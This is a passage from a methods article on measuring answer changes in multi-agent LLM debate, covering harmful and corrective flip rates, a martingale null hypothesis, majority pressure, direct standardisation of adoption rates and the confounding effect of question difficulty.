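Self-consistency also has a low harm rate, but it repairs only 18% of wrong answers. No agent in that column read a peer's message, so its flips come only from sampling and voting. Some of HCP-MAD's flips don't come from persuasion either. On 5.57% of questions, the additional agents' vote decided the final answer, and neither of the original two agents had to change its answer.

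HCP-MAD's harm rate is low partly because most of the correct starting answers never went to debate. The two models initially agreed on 80.12% of questions, and 92.16% of those agreed answers were correct, which accounts for about 73.8 of the 81.05 percentage points of correct starting answers. Only the remaining 7.2 or so points were at risk, and HCP-MAD lost 1.13 of them, or roughly 16%. By the same calculation, it corrected about half of the wrong answers that went to debate.

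So on the questions HCP-MAD debates, its harm rate is close to the 18% of standard debate. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 18% includes questions on which all the agents agreed from the start, and standard debate presumably had a higher harm rate on contested ones. Early stopping doesn't seem to explain the higher accuracy, since Liu and colleagues got 86.36% on MMLU with it switched off. The debate prompt may matter more. It instructs agents to change their answer only if they find a specific error in their own reasoning.

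The standard-debate column also disagrees with the paper's main results. Its shares imply a final accuracy of 72.92%, but the main results give standard debate 77.95% on MMLU with Llama-3.1-70B and 83.85% with Qwen2.5-32B. The HCP-MAD column does match the main results. The mismatch may arise because the standard-debate column counts individual agents' answers while the main results count the group's vote. If the true figure were 83.85% from the same starting accuracy, debate would have helped, so the 14.85% is too unreliable to cite as a general estimate of the harm debate does. Adding up the cells of any published matrix and comparing the totals with the reported accuracy is a quick check worth doing.

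### When harmful flips outnumber corrective ones

Wynn and colleagues found more harmful than corrective flips across their experiments. They formed ten teams of three from their GPT, Llama and Mistral models, some with a mix of models and some with three copies of one model, and had each team debate for two rounds. They used 100 random questions each from MMLU, CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), with five repetitions.

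Majority-vote accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and dataset. It fell for all ten teams on CommonsenseQA and for seven on MMLU, but rose for six on GSM8K.

Harmful flips can outnumber corrective ones even when agents give up correct answers no more readily than wrong ones, because an agent that starts with more correct answers has more of them to lose. If agents give up both at the same rate, one that starts with GPT-4o-mini's solo accuracy on MMLU, 82.6%, will make 4.7 harmful flips for every corrective one. At Llama's 55.6% the ratio is 1.25, and at Mistral's 34.0% it is 0.5, or about two corrective flips for every harmful one.

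Equal rates therefore pull every team towards 50%. Eighteen of the 21 falls are in teams that started above that level, and those falls could have happened even if the correction rate was equal to the harm rate or somewhat higher. The other three are more informative. The break-even formula applies to a team's vote just as it does to an agent's answer, so each result puts a limit on the ratio of the vote's correction rate to its harm rate:

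| Team | Dataset | Vote before | Vote after | Correction rate ÷ harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mistral | MMLU | 33.6% | 24.4% | Below 0.51 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | MMLU | 40.0% | 28.0% | Below 0.67 |
| Three Mistral | CommonsenseQA | 44.4% | 39.4% | Below 0.80 |
| Three Mistral | GSM8K | 43.6% | 46.4% | Above 0.77 |
| Three Llama | MMLU | 61.6% | 57.8% | Below 1.60 |
| One of each model | MMLU | 57.8% | 63.4% | Above 1.37 |
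| One GPT, two Llama | GSM8K | 88.4% | 92.8% | Above 7.6 |

The first two teams started with mostly wrong answers and still got worse, so high starting accuracy can't explain their decline. Their votes must have lost at least 27% and 30% of the questions they initially got right, and they must have repaired wrong answers at a lower rate than they lost correct ones. The drop on CommonsenseQA implies the same, but at 5 points, with standard errors of 2.7 and 3.9, it could be noise. The team of one GPT and two Llamas must have repaired wrong votes at more than seven times the rate at which it lost correct ones. The three-Llama result is compatible with either rate being higher.

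A weak team can have a higher harm rate than a strong one even if the members of both respond to peers in the same way. Wynn and colleagues also found that correct agents were most likely to flip when no peer agreed with them, and less likely as more peers did. In a team of three whose members are each right 34% of the time, independently of one another, a correct agent has no peer who agrees with it in 44% of cases. At 82.6% accuracy, this happens in 3% of cases. A matrix therefore usually needs a further split by how many peers agree with the agent.

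They also tried telling agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. The number of harmful flips didn't fall, and in many cases it rose. The payoff instruction was in place from round 0, so it may also have changed how many correct answers there were to lose. Harm rates are therefore better than counts for judging this kind of intervention.

### A null hypothesis for the matrix

Equal rates are a useful baseline for testing whether agents protect correct answers. Choi and colleagues provide a better baseline for testing whether debate changes accuracy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale during debate, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

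Their model works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that colour's share of its urn. After reading a round of answers, its own included, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each. Suppose the urn holds $S$ balls, of which a share $p$ are the correct colour, and the agent reads $n$ answers that are each correct with probability $p$. The expected share afterwards is

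$$\frac{pS + pn}{S + n} = p$$

If the agent has 6 correct balls out of 10 and reads five answers, it adds on average 3 correct balls and 2 others, which makes 9 out of 15, still 60%. The belief may rise or fall a lot on a particular question, but these changes average out.

In the transition matrix, harmful and corrective flips should therefore be equally common as shares of all answers, which puts the rates at break-even, $b/h = a/(1-a)$. The memoryless redraw described earlier also has this ratio.

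The excess of harmful flips that Wynn and colleagues report therefore departs from this null hypothesis, even for accurate agents. It means that debate lowered the agents' accuracy, but not that agents were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, which would be a departure from equal rates.

McNemar's test is the standard way to test whether two kinds of flip are equally common. It ignores answers that stayed correct or stayed wrong. If each of the 1,474 MMLU questions contributed one answer, Liu's standard-debate column corresponds to about 219 harmful flips and 90 corrective ones. The difference of 129 is more than seven times its standard error, $\sqrt{219+90}$ or about 17.6. When several agents answer each question, the analyst should resample whole questions instead, as Hao and Batra do.

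#### What the result assumes

The urn model leaves out the content of the arguments, so each answer adds one ball, however good its reasoning. The proof also requires that the agent's belief equal the average belief among the agents it reads, counting itself. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition, and so does an agent that rereads only its own answer. Choi and colleagues give examples where the condition can fail for agents connected in a line or a ring.

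Individual agents in mixed teams generally don't meet the condition. Suppose a strong agent whose urn holds 8 correct balls out of 10 debates a weak one with 5 out of 10. Each reads both answers, of which 1.3 are correct on average. The strong agent's expected belief falls from 80% to 77.5%, and the weak agent's rises from 50% to 52.5%. The two are equally persuasive, since every answer counts for one ball. The average stays at 65%, and Choi and colleagues show that this holds for fully connected mixed teams as long as all the urns start with the same number of balls. In a mixed team, then, the null hypothesis applies to a matrix pooled over all the agents, and under it a weak model is expected to gain and a strong model to lose.

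The invented debate at the start of this section departs from the null because both models adopted correct answers more readily than wrong ones, which raised average accuracy from 65% to 75%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows how this can happen in the urn model. If agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness, the expected belief in the correct answer rises. Other features of a message can have the opposite effect. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), wrong responses were consistently longer than correct ones, and accuracy dropped as the debate went on, possibly because the long responses made up most of what the agents read.

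*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a model in which agents infer a hidden concept from each other's answers, and in which debate can beat a vote on the starting answers. The two theories don't contradict each other because they start from different assumptions, and neither determines in advance what a given transcript will show.

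#### How well it fits

The evidence for the null is mixed. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds on seven benchmarks and describe it as essentially flat. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy changed by about a point or less between round 1 and round 5 on four of the seven benchmarks. But it fell by about 4.5 points on both arithmetic and GSM8K, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

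The lines also start at round 1. Agents answering alone averaged 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on GSM8K, compared with 54.0% and 77.4% in round 1. If round 1 is the first round after the agents read each other's responses, as the gap suggests, the largest change came before the flat stretch began. Some of the drop may come from the 512-token limit on responses, which could have cut off answers.

A more direct check supports the theory. Choi and colleagues took groups of agents partway through debates on formal logic and ran the next round five times from the same point. In all six comparisons, the new round's average accuracy was within 2.3 points of the previous round's.

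Data that fit the null hypothesis don't show that agents ignore each other. In one of Liu's examples, two agents answer a school mathematics problem with 12 and 8, and 8 is correct. Each then says it agrees with the other, and they swap answers. One flip is harmful and the other corrective, so accuracy doesn't change even though each agent followed its peer. A departure from the null doesn't prove peer influence either, since accuracy can also change in a no-peer control.

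### Moves from one wrong answer to another

The two-by-two matrix puts an agent that keeps its wrong answer in the same cell as an agent that drops it for a different wrong answer. For measuring accuracy this makes no difference. For measuring influence it hides part of what the analyst is looking for, so the row for wrong starting answers should have three cells:

| Receiver starts wrong | Becomes correct | Keeps the same wrong answer | Moves to a different wrong answer |
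|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (500) | 240 | 245 | 15 |
| Strong model (200) | 60 | 125 | 15 |

The third cell, which counts moves from one wrong answer to another, is small in this example but can be large in real debates. Such moves made up about a third of the cases of strict conformity in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. The cell is always empty on yes/no questions, which makes influence look lower than on questions with many options.

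Another of Liu's examples, a physics question whose correct answer is B, shows how the finer table separates adoptions from other changes of answer. The two agents start with A and C. In the next round, the first agent moves from A to B, and the second moves from C to A, the answer its peer has just abandoned. The two-by-two matrix records one correction and one answer that stayed wrong. But the correction wasn't an adoption, because no peer had proposed B, while the second agent's move from one wrong answer to another was. The second agent adopts B from the first only in the following round. An analyst studying influence therefore needs to record, for every flip, whether a peer already held the new answer.

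### Why each round needs its own matrix

Combining the flips from all rounds into one matrix can reverse which answers appear more likely to flip, correct or wrong ones. Suppose agents give 1,000 starting answers, of which 900 are correct. In round 1, they change 30% of the correct answers to wrong ones and 40% of the wrong answers to correct ones, which leaves 670 correct and 330 wrong. In round 2, no answers change. The combined matrix then shows 17% of correct answers (270 of 1,570) becoming wrong and 9% of wrong answers (40 of 430) becoming correct.

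| | Harm rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Round 2 | 0 of 670 (0%) | 0 of 330 (0%) |
| Both rounds pooled | 270 of 1,570 (17%) | 40 of 430 (9%) |

In round 1, agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned correct ones. The pooled matrix makes the correction rate appear lower than the abandonment rate. This is because few agents changed their answers in round 2, which began with more than three times as many wrong answers as round 1 and fewer correct ones, so pooling diluted the correction rate more. Pooling also counts an agent that leaves the correct answer and later returns to it as one harmful flip and one corrective flip, even though it ended with the answer it started with.

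Wynn and colleagues give both a pooled breakdown and one by round, and the one by round is more informative. Harmful flips made up a larger share of answers in round 2 than in round 1. Where accuracy had already fallen, there were fewer correct answers that could flip, so the larger share means that the harm rate itself rose.

#### Projecting later rounds

The rates from round 1 don't reliably predict where a longer debate would end, because the correction rate has to fall as the models run out of questions on which one can correct the other. In the invented debate, the weak model's rates of 48% and 4% give a long-run accuracy of 92%. But both models started wrong on the same 100 of the 1,000 questions, and neither comes up with new answers, so neither can exceed 90%.

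Corrections also run out in real debates. Choi and colleagues locked each agent's answer once it was correct, which set the agents' harm rate to zero. If the correction rate were constant, the number of wrong answers would then fall by the same proportion every round until almost none were left. But on 126 formal logic questions, the group's vote was wrong on 43 after two rounds, 41 after three and 40 after five.

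Correction also depends on how many peers are right. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) groups standard debates between four Qwen3-30B-A3B agents on AIME, a mathematics competition, by how many agents were correct in the first round. When two of the four were correct, 93.4% of the agents' answers were correct by round 5, so the agents must have corrected at least 87% of the initially wrong answers. When at most one was correct, that share was 7.6%, so they corrected at most about 10%. The questions in the second group are surely harder too, but no single correction rate could describe both groups.

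Multiplying a matrix by itself to project a second round also requires its rows and columns to describe the same states. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) multiplies a table by itself as a rough approximation of how groups move towards the truth, but the table's rows are valid and invalid criticisms and its columns are correct and incorrect outcomes. The result isn't a forecast of the next round, because outcomes and criticisms are different states.

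*Social transition schemes* (Kerr, 1981) models decision-making in human groups as a random process that moves between states. Each state is the split of opinion in the whole group, such as four members against two, rather than one member's answer. For four agents and a single correct answer, the states would be zero to four correct agents. This model is more suitable because it lets the chance of a correction depend on how many agents are already right, but the analyst has to estimate 20 separate probabilities instead of two, which takes far more debates.

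## Adjusting for majority pressure

The transition matrix sorts receivers by whether they started out right, but not by how many peers agreed with them. Receivers that start out right usually have more peers who agree with them. In the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues, 52% of correct receivers had three of their four peers agreeing with them, compared with 29% of wrong receivers that had at least one correct peer. These figures, and those below from the same free debates, cover only receivers that kept their answer in the no-peer control.

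Agents are less likely to abandon an answer when other agents support it, whether or not it is right. Wynn and colleagues found that correct agents change their answers less often as more peers agree with them, so a low harm rate may reflect the number of agreeing peers more than good judgement.

### Why a stronger model's answers come with more votes

The two invented models from the first example are right 80% and 50% of the time and disagree on 550 of 1,000 questions. Suppose three more agents join them, each independently right 60% of the time, with errors spread evenly over three wrong options. On average, 1.8 of the three agree with a correct answer and 0.4 with any particular wrong one. The strong model is right in 400 of the 550 disagreements and the weak model in 100, so an average of 1.4 added agents back the strong model's answer and 0.65 back the weak model's. The strong model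 would therefore win more adoptions even if receivers only counted votes.

In this example, separating correct from wrong answers also removes the difference in votes, because the agents make their errors independently. But *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) points out that real models' errors are strongly correlated, so a wrong majority can form and outvote a correct minority. Copies of one model are the extreme case. When Hao and colleagues ran five copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperature 0, the copies disagreed on only 67 of 4,900 questions. A team with two such copies would count that model's answer twice on nearly every question, whether it was right or wrong.

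Models can change their verdicts in response to votes that carry no information. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* studied a panel of seven judge models and replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones that had template justifications. Of the resulting flips, 89.5% went to whichever verdict happened to be in the majority. However, asking the judges to take a second look, with no peers, reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. A panel may therefore become unanimous without following its majority.

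Counting adoptions by sender also gives too much credit to models that are often in the majority. If a receiver adopts an answer that three peers hold, the count credits each of the three with a full adoption, even though the influence came from the whole group.

### What to record for each receiver

Three counts describe the votes a receiver sees:

- **Support for its own answer:** the number of peers who gave the same answer as the receiver.
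- **Support for the correct answer:** the number of peers who are right. If the receiver is wrong and this is at least one, the case is a correction opportunity.
- **The largest wrong bloc:** the largest number of peers who share one wrong answer, leaving out the receiver's own.

Suppose the correct answer is C and five agents answer C, B, B, B and D:

| Receiver | Support for own answer | Support for correct answer | Largest wrong bloc |
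|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that answered C | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Each agent that answered B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent that answered D | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The last count matters because a receiver with no support may face four peers who all give the same answer or four who each give a different one. Hao and colleagues tried to predict which correct receivers would adopt a wrong answer. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a receiver that switched above one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A predictor using four features of the peers' answers scored 0.789, while one using four features unrelated to the peers, such as the receiver's confidence, scored 0.479. The largest wrong bloc and the support for the receiver's own answer carried the most weight in the prediction.

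Without these counts, a high rate of agreeing with the majority is hard to interpret. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied teams of ten copies of a small model and measured how often agents adopted the most common peer answer. The rate was 85.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on a hard subset of MMLU, but this figure isn't split by whether the answer was right or how many peers held it. The same agents lost 12.9% of their correct answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones, so following the majority wasn't always harmful. On hard arithmetic questions, Ministral-3-8B lost 70.0% of its correct answers but adopted the most common peer answer only 26.5% of the time. Its agents also agreed with each other less than they did without peers (42.3% against 55.2%), so majority pressure probably doesn't explain most of the losses.

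#### Not every vote counts the same

Some votes may have more influence than others, but a count of supporters treats them all as equal. Hu and Qu compared the effect of how many times a wrong answer appears in the prompt with the effect of how many speakers give it. One repetition with no speaker attached moved the model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker. An answer restated several times in one long message could therefore have more influence than its single vote suggests.

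Group labels also affect how often a model adopts its peers' answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong option. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label. When the prompt put the model in an arbitrary "blue" group, the rate was 16.4% if the peers were also blue and 4.2% if they were green. The rate was 6.9% when the prompt identified the peers as GPT models and the model as belonging to another family.

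Adding a correct peer didn't always help either. Across the three kinds of label Soffer and colleagues tested, models facing a wrong majority from their own group conformed 16.7% of the time without a correct ally and 16.4% of the time with one from the same group. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the label effects, so these effects may be weaker in debates where agents write out their arguments. Still, it is safer to keep peers anonymous, or at least to record which labels the receiver saw.

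### How the denominator changes the verdict

With these counts, an analyst can ask whether receivers adopt correct answers more readily than wrong ones. The GPT-4o data give a different answer depending on what goes in the denominator. Here are the results for the condition in which receivers saw peer answers without reasoning:

| Measure | Corrective adoption | Harmful adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adoptions | 349 | 295 |
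| Share of all receivers in that starting state | 19.3% of 1,811 | 20.1% of 1,466 |
| Share of receivers with an opportunity | 37.9% of 920 | 20.1% of 1,466 |
| Share after standardising over support | 33.1% | 24.4% |

The debate looks mildly helpful if we count adoptions, but neutral or slightly harmful if we divide those counts by the number of receivers in each starting state. The results differ because more receivers started out wrong than correct.

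Of the 1,811 wrong receivers, 891 had no correct peer, so they couldn't have adopted a correct answer. Leaving them out nearly doubles the corrective rate. The harmful rate doesn't change, because the sample contains only questions on which the agents disagreed, so every correct receiver had at least one wrong peer.

The 37.9% makes the result look better than it is, however, because the wrong receivers in that group had fewer allies than the correct ones. Standardising over support shrinks the gap from about 18 percentage points to 9.

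The choice of denominator matters just as much when comparing senders. In the debates of *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* where one agent of three had read a false passage, its peers switched towards its answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 times for an uninformed peer's answer. But the misinformed agent had more chances to sway its peers, because it disagreed with a given peer in 50–93% of cases, compared with 7–39% for an uninformed agent. As a share of disagreements, receivers adopted its answer no more often than an uninformed peer's. This comparison still needs to be split by correctness, because the uninformed peer was usually right when it dissented.

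### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to compare disease rates between populations of different ages. As *Cancer outcomes research* explains, they calculate the rate in each age and sex group, then take a weighted average with the same weights for every population. In a debate, the groups are levels of support. If $r_s$ is the adoption rate at support level $s$ and $w_s$ is that level's weight, the standardised rate is

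$$R = \sum_s w_s r_s$$

The harmful and corrective rates use the same weights, so a difference in support can no longer make one larger than the other.

Hao and colleagues took the weights from the two groups of receivers combined:

| Peers sharing the receiver's answer | Correct receivers | Harmful adoption | Wrong receivers with an opportunity | Corrective adoption | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
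| 0 | 98 | 68.4% | 178 | 60.1% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 238 | 41.6% | 219 | 47.9% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 362 | 22.4% | 253 | 34.0% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 768 | 6.3% | 270 | 18.9% | 43.5% |

There are 2,386 receivers in total, and 276 of them (98 + 178) have no support, which gives the first weight of 11.6%. The standardised corrective rate is

$$\frac{276 \times 60.1 + 457 \times 47.9 + 615 \times 34.0 + 1038 \times 18.9}{2386} = 33.1\%$$

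and the standardised harmful rate is

$$\frac{276 \times 68.4 + 457 \times 41.6 + 615 \times 22.4 + 1038 \times 6.3}{2386} = 24.4\%$$

The gap is 8.75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.27 to 13.44. Hao and colleagues got the interval by resampling whole questions and recalculating the weights each time.

When receivers also read their peers' reasoning, the unadjusted rates are about 48% for corrective adoption and 26% for harmful adoption. Standardising with the same weights gives 40.4% and 32.1%, which reduces the gap from 22 points to 8.33 (interval 3.60 to 13.17). Reading the reasoning raised both rates by 7 or 8 points, so it made GPT-4o more likely to adopt its peers' answers without making it noticeably better at telling good answers from bad ones.

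#### The choice of weights

A standardised rate is hypothetical and depends on the weights. The gap in the answers-only condition is 10.0 points if the weights come only from the correct receivers, and 6.8 points if they come only from the wrong receivers with an opportunity. Both have the same sign as the published gap, which is reassuring, but readers need to know the weights to interpret any of these numbers.

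Giving most of the weight to isolated receivers, those with no support, would reverse the result and make debate look harmful. These receivers gave up correct answers more often than they adopted correct ones, by 68.4% to 60.1% with answers only and by 95.9% to 75.8% with reasoning. Part of this gap comes from how changes are counted, because an isolated correct receiver counts as harmed if it adopts any peer's answer, while an isolated wrong receiver that switches to another wrong answer doesn't count as corrected.

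The bottom row is the fairest comparison in the table because the votes are split the same way in both cases. Three peers agree with the receiver and one disagrees, so the dissenter must be wrong if the receiver is right, and correct if the receiver has an opportunity. With answers only, receivers followed a correct dissenter three times as often as a wrong one (18.9% against 6.3%), and with reasoning a little over twice as often (14.8% against 6.5%). In the other rows, the same number of peers support the receiver's answer in both cases, but the opposition may differ because the remaining peers can agree with each other or split.

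#### Standardising a comparison of senders

The same method works for comparing senders. Suppose the strong model has a second copy on the team, and take only the cases in which the sender is right and the receiver is wrong. Both senders follow the same rule, under which adoption depends only on how many other peers hold the sender's answer:

| Other peers holding the sender's answer | Strong model sends | Weak model sends |
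|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| 2 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All cases | 220 of 400 (55%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

The strong model leads by 11 points even with correctness fixed, because its copy often votes with it. Standardising with pooled weights of 30%, 26% and 44% gives both models a rate of 52.8%. The top row is also worth reporting separately, because it is the only one where an adoption can be attributed entirely to one sender.

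The standardised figures measure persuasiveness only if the cases in each row are alike in every other respect that affects adoption. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* calls this assumption conditional exchangeability. It fails if, for example, the strong model's unsupported answers come from harder questions than the weak model's.

### Choosing the peers' answers by hand

An experimenter can also control the votes directly by writing the peers' answers. Hao and colleagues took 250 GPT-4o receivers, one per question, that had started wrong and kept their answer in the no-peer control. In four separate calls, each receiver saw four peer answers, of which zero to three were correct:

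| Correct peers | Final accuracy | Change from the row above (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% | |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% | +8.4 points (5.2 to 12.0) |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% | +47.2 points (41.2 to 53.2) |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% | +28.0 points (22.4 to 33.6) |

Only the step from zero to one correct peer leaves the majority unchanged. In both conditions, three peers share the same wrong answer, while the fourth gives a different wrong answer in the first condition and the correct answer in the second. The 8.4-point gain is therefore the benefit of making the correct answer available while a wrong majority stays in place. The step to two correct peers also breaks up that majority, and the step to three creates a correct one. These two steps account for 75 of the 84 points gained, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the answer being correct from the effect of the extra votes.

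The experimenter could separate the effect of the number of votes from the effect of correctness by repeating the same conditions with a second wrong answer in place of the correct one. Two and then three peers would be given this answer, and the experimenter would measure how often receivers adopt it. If receivers followed three peers to a wrong answer almost as often as to a correct one, the number of votes would explain most of the gain.

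Hand-written peer answers also allow a fair comparison of receivers. Hao and colleagues found 14,055 cases in which a GPT-4o agent and a Qwen3-Plus agent had both started with the correct answer. They showed both models the same four anonymous peer answers, three giving the same wrong answer and one giving the correct answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer 5.05% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 2.91%. Because both models had equal support, the difference of 2.14 percentage points (interval 1.54 to 2.72) reflects how they respond.

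In the free debates, correct GPT-4o receivers with one supporter and three opponents adopted a wrong peer answer 41.6% of the time. In the hand-written version of that split, they adopted the majority's answer only 4.05% of the time, probably because the questions differ. The 14,055 cases cover 3,049 questions, so most of those questions must come from outside the 1,040 on which the GPT-4o agents had disagreed. In a free debate, three of five agents usually get a question wrong only if it is hard for that model, and a correct agent may then be less sure of its answer. The agents' own wrong answers may also be more tempting than constructed ones. Sorting receivers by support therefore also sorts them by difficulty, and standardising over support doesn't correct for difficulty.

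### Results by starting position

Many teams have only three agents, and for them an exact count of supporters adds little to knowing who was in the majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used this simpler split between majority and minority. Its agents solved Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles by working out each player's role from what the players said about one another. A knight always tells the truth, a knave always lies and a spy may do either.

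Wu and Li measured each model's solo accuracy and stated confidence on 100 six-player puzzles, then used the results to build four mixed teams and two teams made up of copies of a single model. The default team combined a high-, a medium- and a low-accuracy model (GPT-5-nano, Qwen-turbo and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite). Each agent first assigned a role to every player. The team then debated one player at a time, and the agents could revise their answers after each debate.

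Agents that started in a correct majority finished with the correct answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they were. Agents that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves far less often, and the models differed a lot:

| Model starting in a wrong majority | Finished correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 34.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, default team | 3.6% |

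Wu and colleagues describe the agents in this table as facing a wrong majority, but the key to their chart defines them as members of it, so they are wrong agents with support rather than correct agents under pressure. The 97% is the rate at which agents kept correct answers, while the table shows the rates at which agents corrected wrong ones. Comparing them therefore doesn't separate the effect of starting out right from the effect of having allies.

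The gap between 34.4% and 3.6% suggests that stronger models are better at leaving a wrong majority, but the comparison isn't well controlled. In a team of three, a wrong majority can mean two wrong agents and one correct one, or three wrong agents, and only the first case is a correction opportunity. The two stronger models both played in a team made up mostly of strong models, where a correct third agent was probably more common. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's correction rate also varied significantly between teams, so it partly reflects the model's teammates. Agents also revised their answers after each player, so their positions before later debates weren't blind starting answers.

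### Splitting questions by how many agents start out right

The easiest way to split the results is by question. For each question, the analyst counts how many agents were right in the first round, then reports final accuracy for each count. This requires no new runs and no record of which agents adopted which answers.

*Beyond Answer Sharing* uses this format to compare standard debate between its four Qwen3-30B-A3B agents with TrueMAD, a version in which each agent also writes advice to every other agent about that agent's particular answer. The table gives the agents' average accuracy in the fifth and last round:

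| Agents right in the first round | AIME, standard | AIME, TrueMAD | GPQA-Diamond, standard | GPQA-Diamond, TrueMAD | TruthfulQA, standard | TruthfulQA, TrueMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 7.6% | 14.7% | 9.8% | 17.2% | 6.6% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 54.7% | 62.8% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 or 4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

When at most one agent started out right, the advice raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three benchmarks. When two agents did, it helped only on GPQA-Diamond, by 8 points. When most agents started out right, it made little difference.

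The split also explains why TrueMAD raised overall accuracy by 5.6 points on AIME but by only 1.4 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the top row, its gain is larger on TruthfulQA (9.1 points against 7.1). But the published averages imply that about 75% of the AIME questions started with at most one correct agent, compared with about 20% on TruthfulQA, so AIME had more questions that the advice could improve.

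The ratio of correction rate to harm rate can mislead for the same reason. For standard debate, *Beyond Answer Sharing* reports a ratio of 0.85 on AIME and 4.31 on TruthfulQA. Correct agents on TruthfulQA were usually in the majority, while most AIME questions started with at most one agent right, so the higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that agents are much better at recognising correct answers on TruthfulQA.

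Another measure in the paper largely removes this difference. It includes only agents in a majority of at least three out of four, and subtracts how often they leave a correct majority from how often they leave a wrong one. The result is 4.6 points on AIME and 2.1 on TruthfulQA. A difference can't be compared directly with a ratio, but TruthfulQA no longer has a large advantage. On both benchmarks, agents with similar support were somewhat more likely to leave a wrong answer than a correct one, which is consistent with the bottom row of the GPT-4o table.

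This format's weakness is that the top row combines questions with one correct agent and questions with none. An analyst who has the transcripts should separate the two, because an agent can't adopt a correct answer that no peer has given. The table is most useful when reported with harm and correction rates for each row.

### When cells are empty

Stratifying can compare two senders only within cells that contain cases for both, and matching has the same limit. A matched analysis pairs each case from one sender with a case from the other that has the same receiver, starting state and support. The analyst has to drop any case without a match.

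Some cells are empty because the combination is impossible. In a group of five, for example, a receiver with three supporters can't also face two dissenters. Other cells are empty by chance. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls the two cases deterministic and random non-positivity, where positivity means that every level of the thing being compared can occur in every cell. Collecting more debates can fill only the cells that are empty by chance.

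The cells most likely to have too few cases are the ones that matter most for comparing strong and weak models. In the invented team with three additional agents, the weak model is the only agent that is right on about 6 questions per 1,000, compared with about 26 for the strong model. If the weak model's answer were adopted in 4 of its 6 cases, its adoption rate would be 67%, but one fewer adoption would lower it to 50%.

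The number of cells also grows quickly. Three models make six pairs of sender and receiver, which become 72 cells with three starting states and four levels of support. Even without a split by sender, the smaller replications by Hao and colleagues have too little data for a detailed table. Five DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents disagreed on only 141 of 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, which yielded 39 harmful and 40 corrective adoptions. Two starting states and four levels of support would leave about 10 adoptions per cell. Even before any split by support, the 95% interval for the corrective share of the 79 adoptions runs from 37.7% to 63.4%.

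The simplest remedy is to merge neighbouring levels, such as zero and one supporter. This leaves some of the majority effect in the comparison, because receivers with no support yield more readily than receivers with one ally. Another remedy is to keep only the cells in which both senders appear. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that such a restriction changes what the analysis estimates, since the result applies only to the cases that remain. If those are mainly questions on which both models have allies, the result is weak evidence of how well either model persuades without them.

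The number of cases in each cell belongs in the table next to the rate. If the cells of interest are empty, researchers can fill any possible combination by writing the peer answers by hand. A regression can also estimate a cell with few cases from neighbouring cells, but only by assuming how adoption changes as more peers support an answer.

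## Question difficulty and argument quality

Two cases can match on who was right and how many peers agreed but differ in how hard the question was. Correct starting answers tend to come from easier questions than wrong starting answers do. A strong model makes most of its errors on hard or misleading questions, where other models are often unsure too. A weak model also misses easy questions, and some of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

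Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. The strong model knows 80 of the answers, the weak model knows 40, and both guess on the rest. The strong model gets 85 right, 5 of them (6%) by guessing. The weak model gets 55 right, 15 of them (27%) by guessing. A receiver that checks the reasoning will presumably find less support for a guess, so the weak model's correct answers may spread less for reasons largely unrelated to how well it argues.

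### How difficulty distorts a comparison of senders

Suppose a third model reads messages from both and responds the same way whichever one sent the message. When it is wrong, it adopts a correct answer 70% of the time on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. When it is right, it switches to a wrong answer 10% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones.

| Starting state | Questions | Strong model sends | Weak model sends |
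|---|---|---|---|
| Sender right, receiver wrong | Easy | 70 of 100 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| | Hard | 30 of 100 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| | All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |
| Sender wrong, receiver right | Easy | 1 of 10 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
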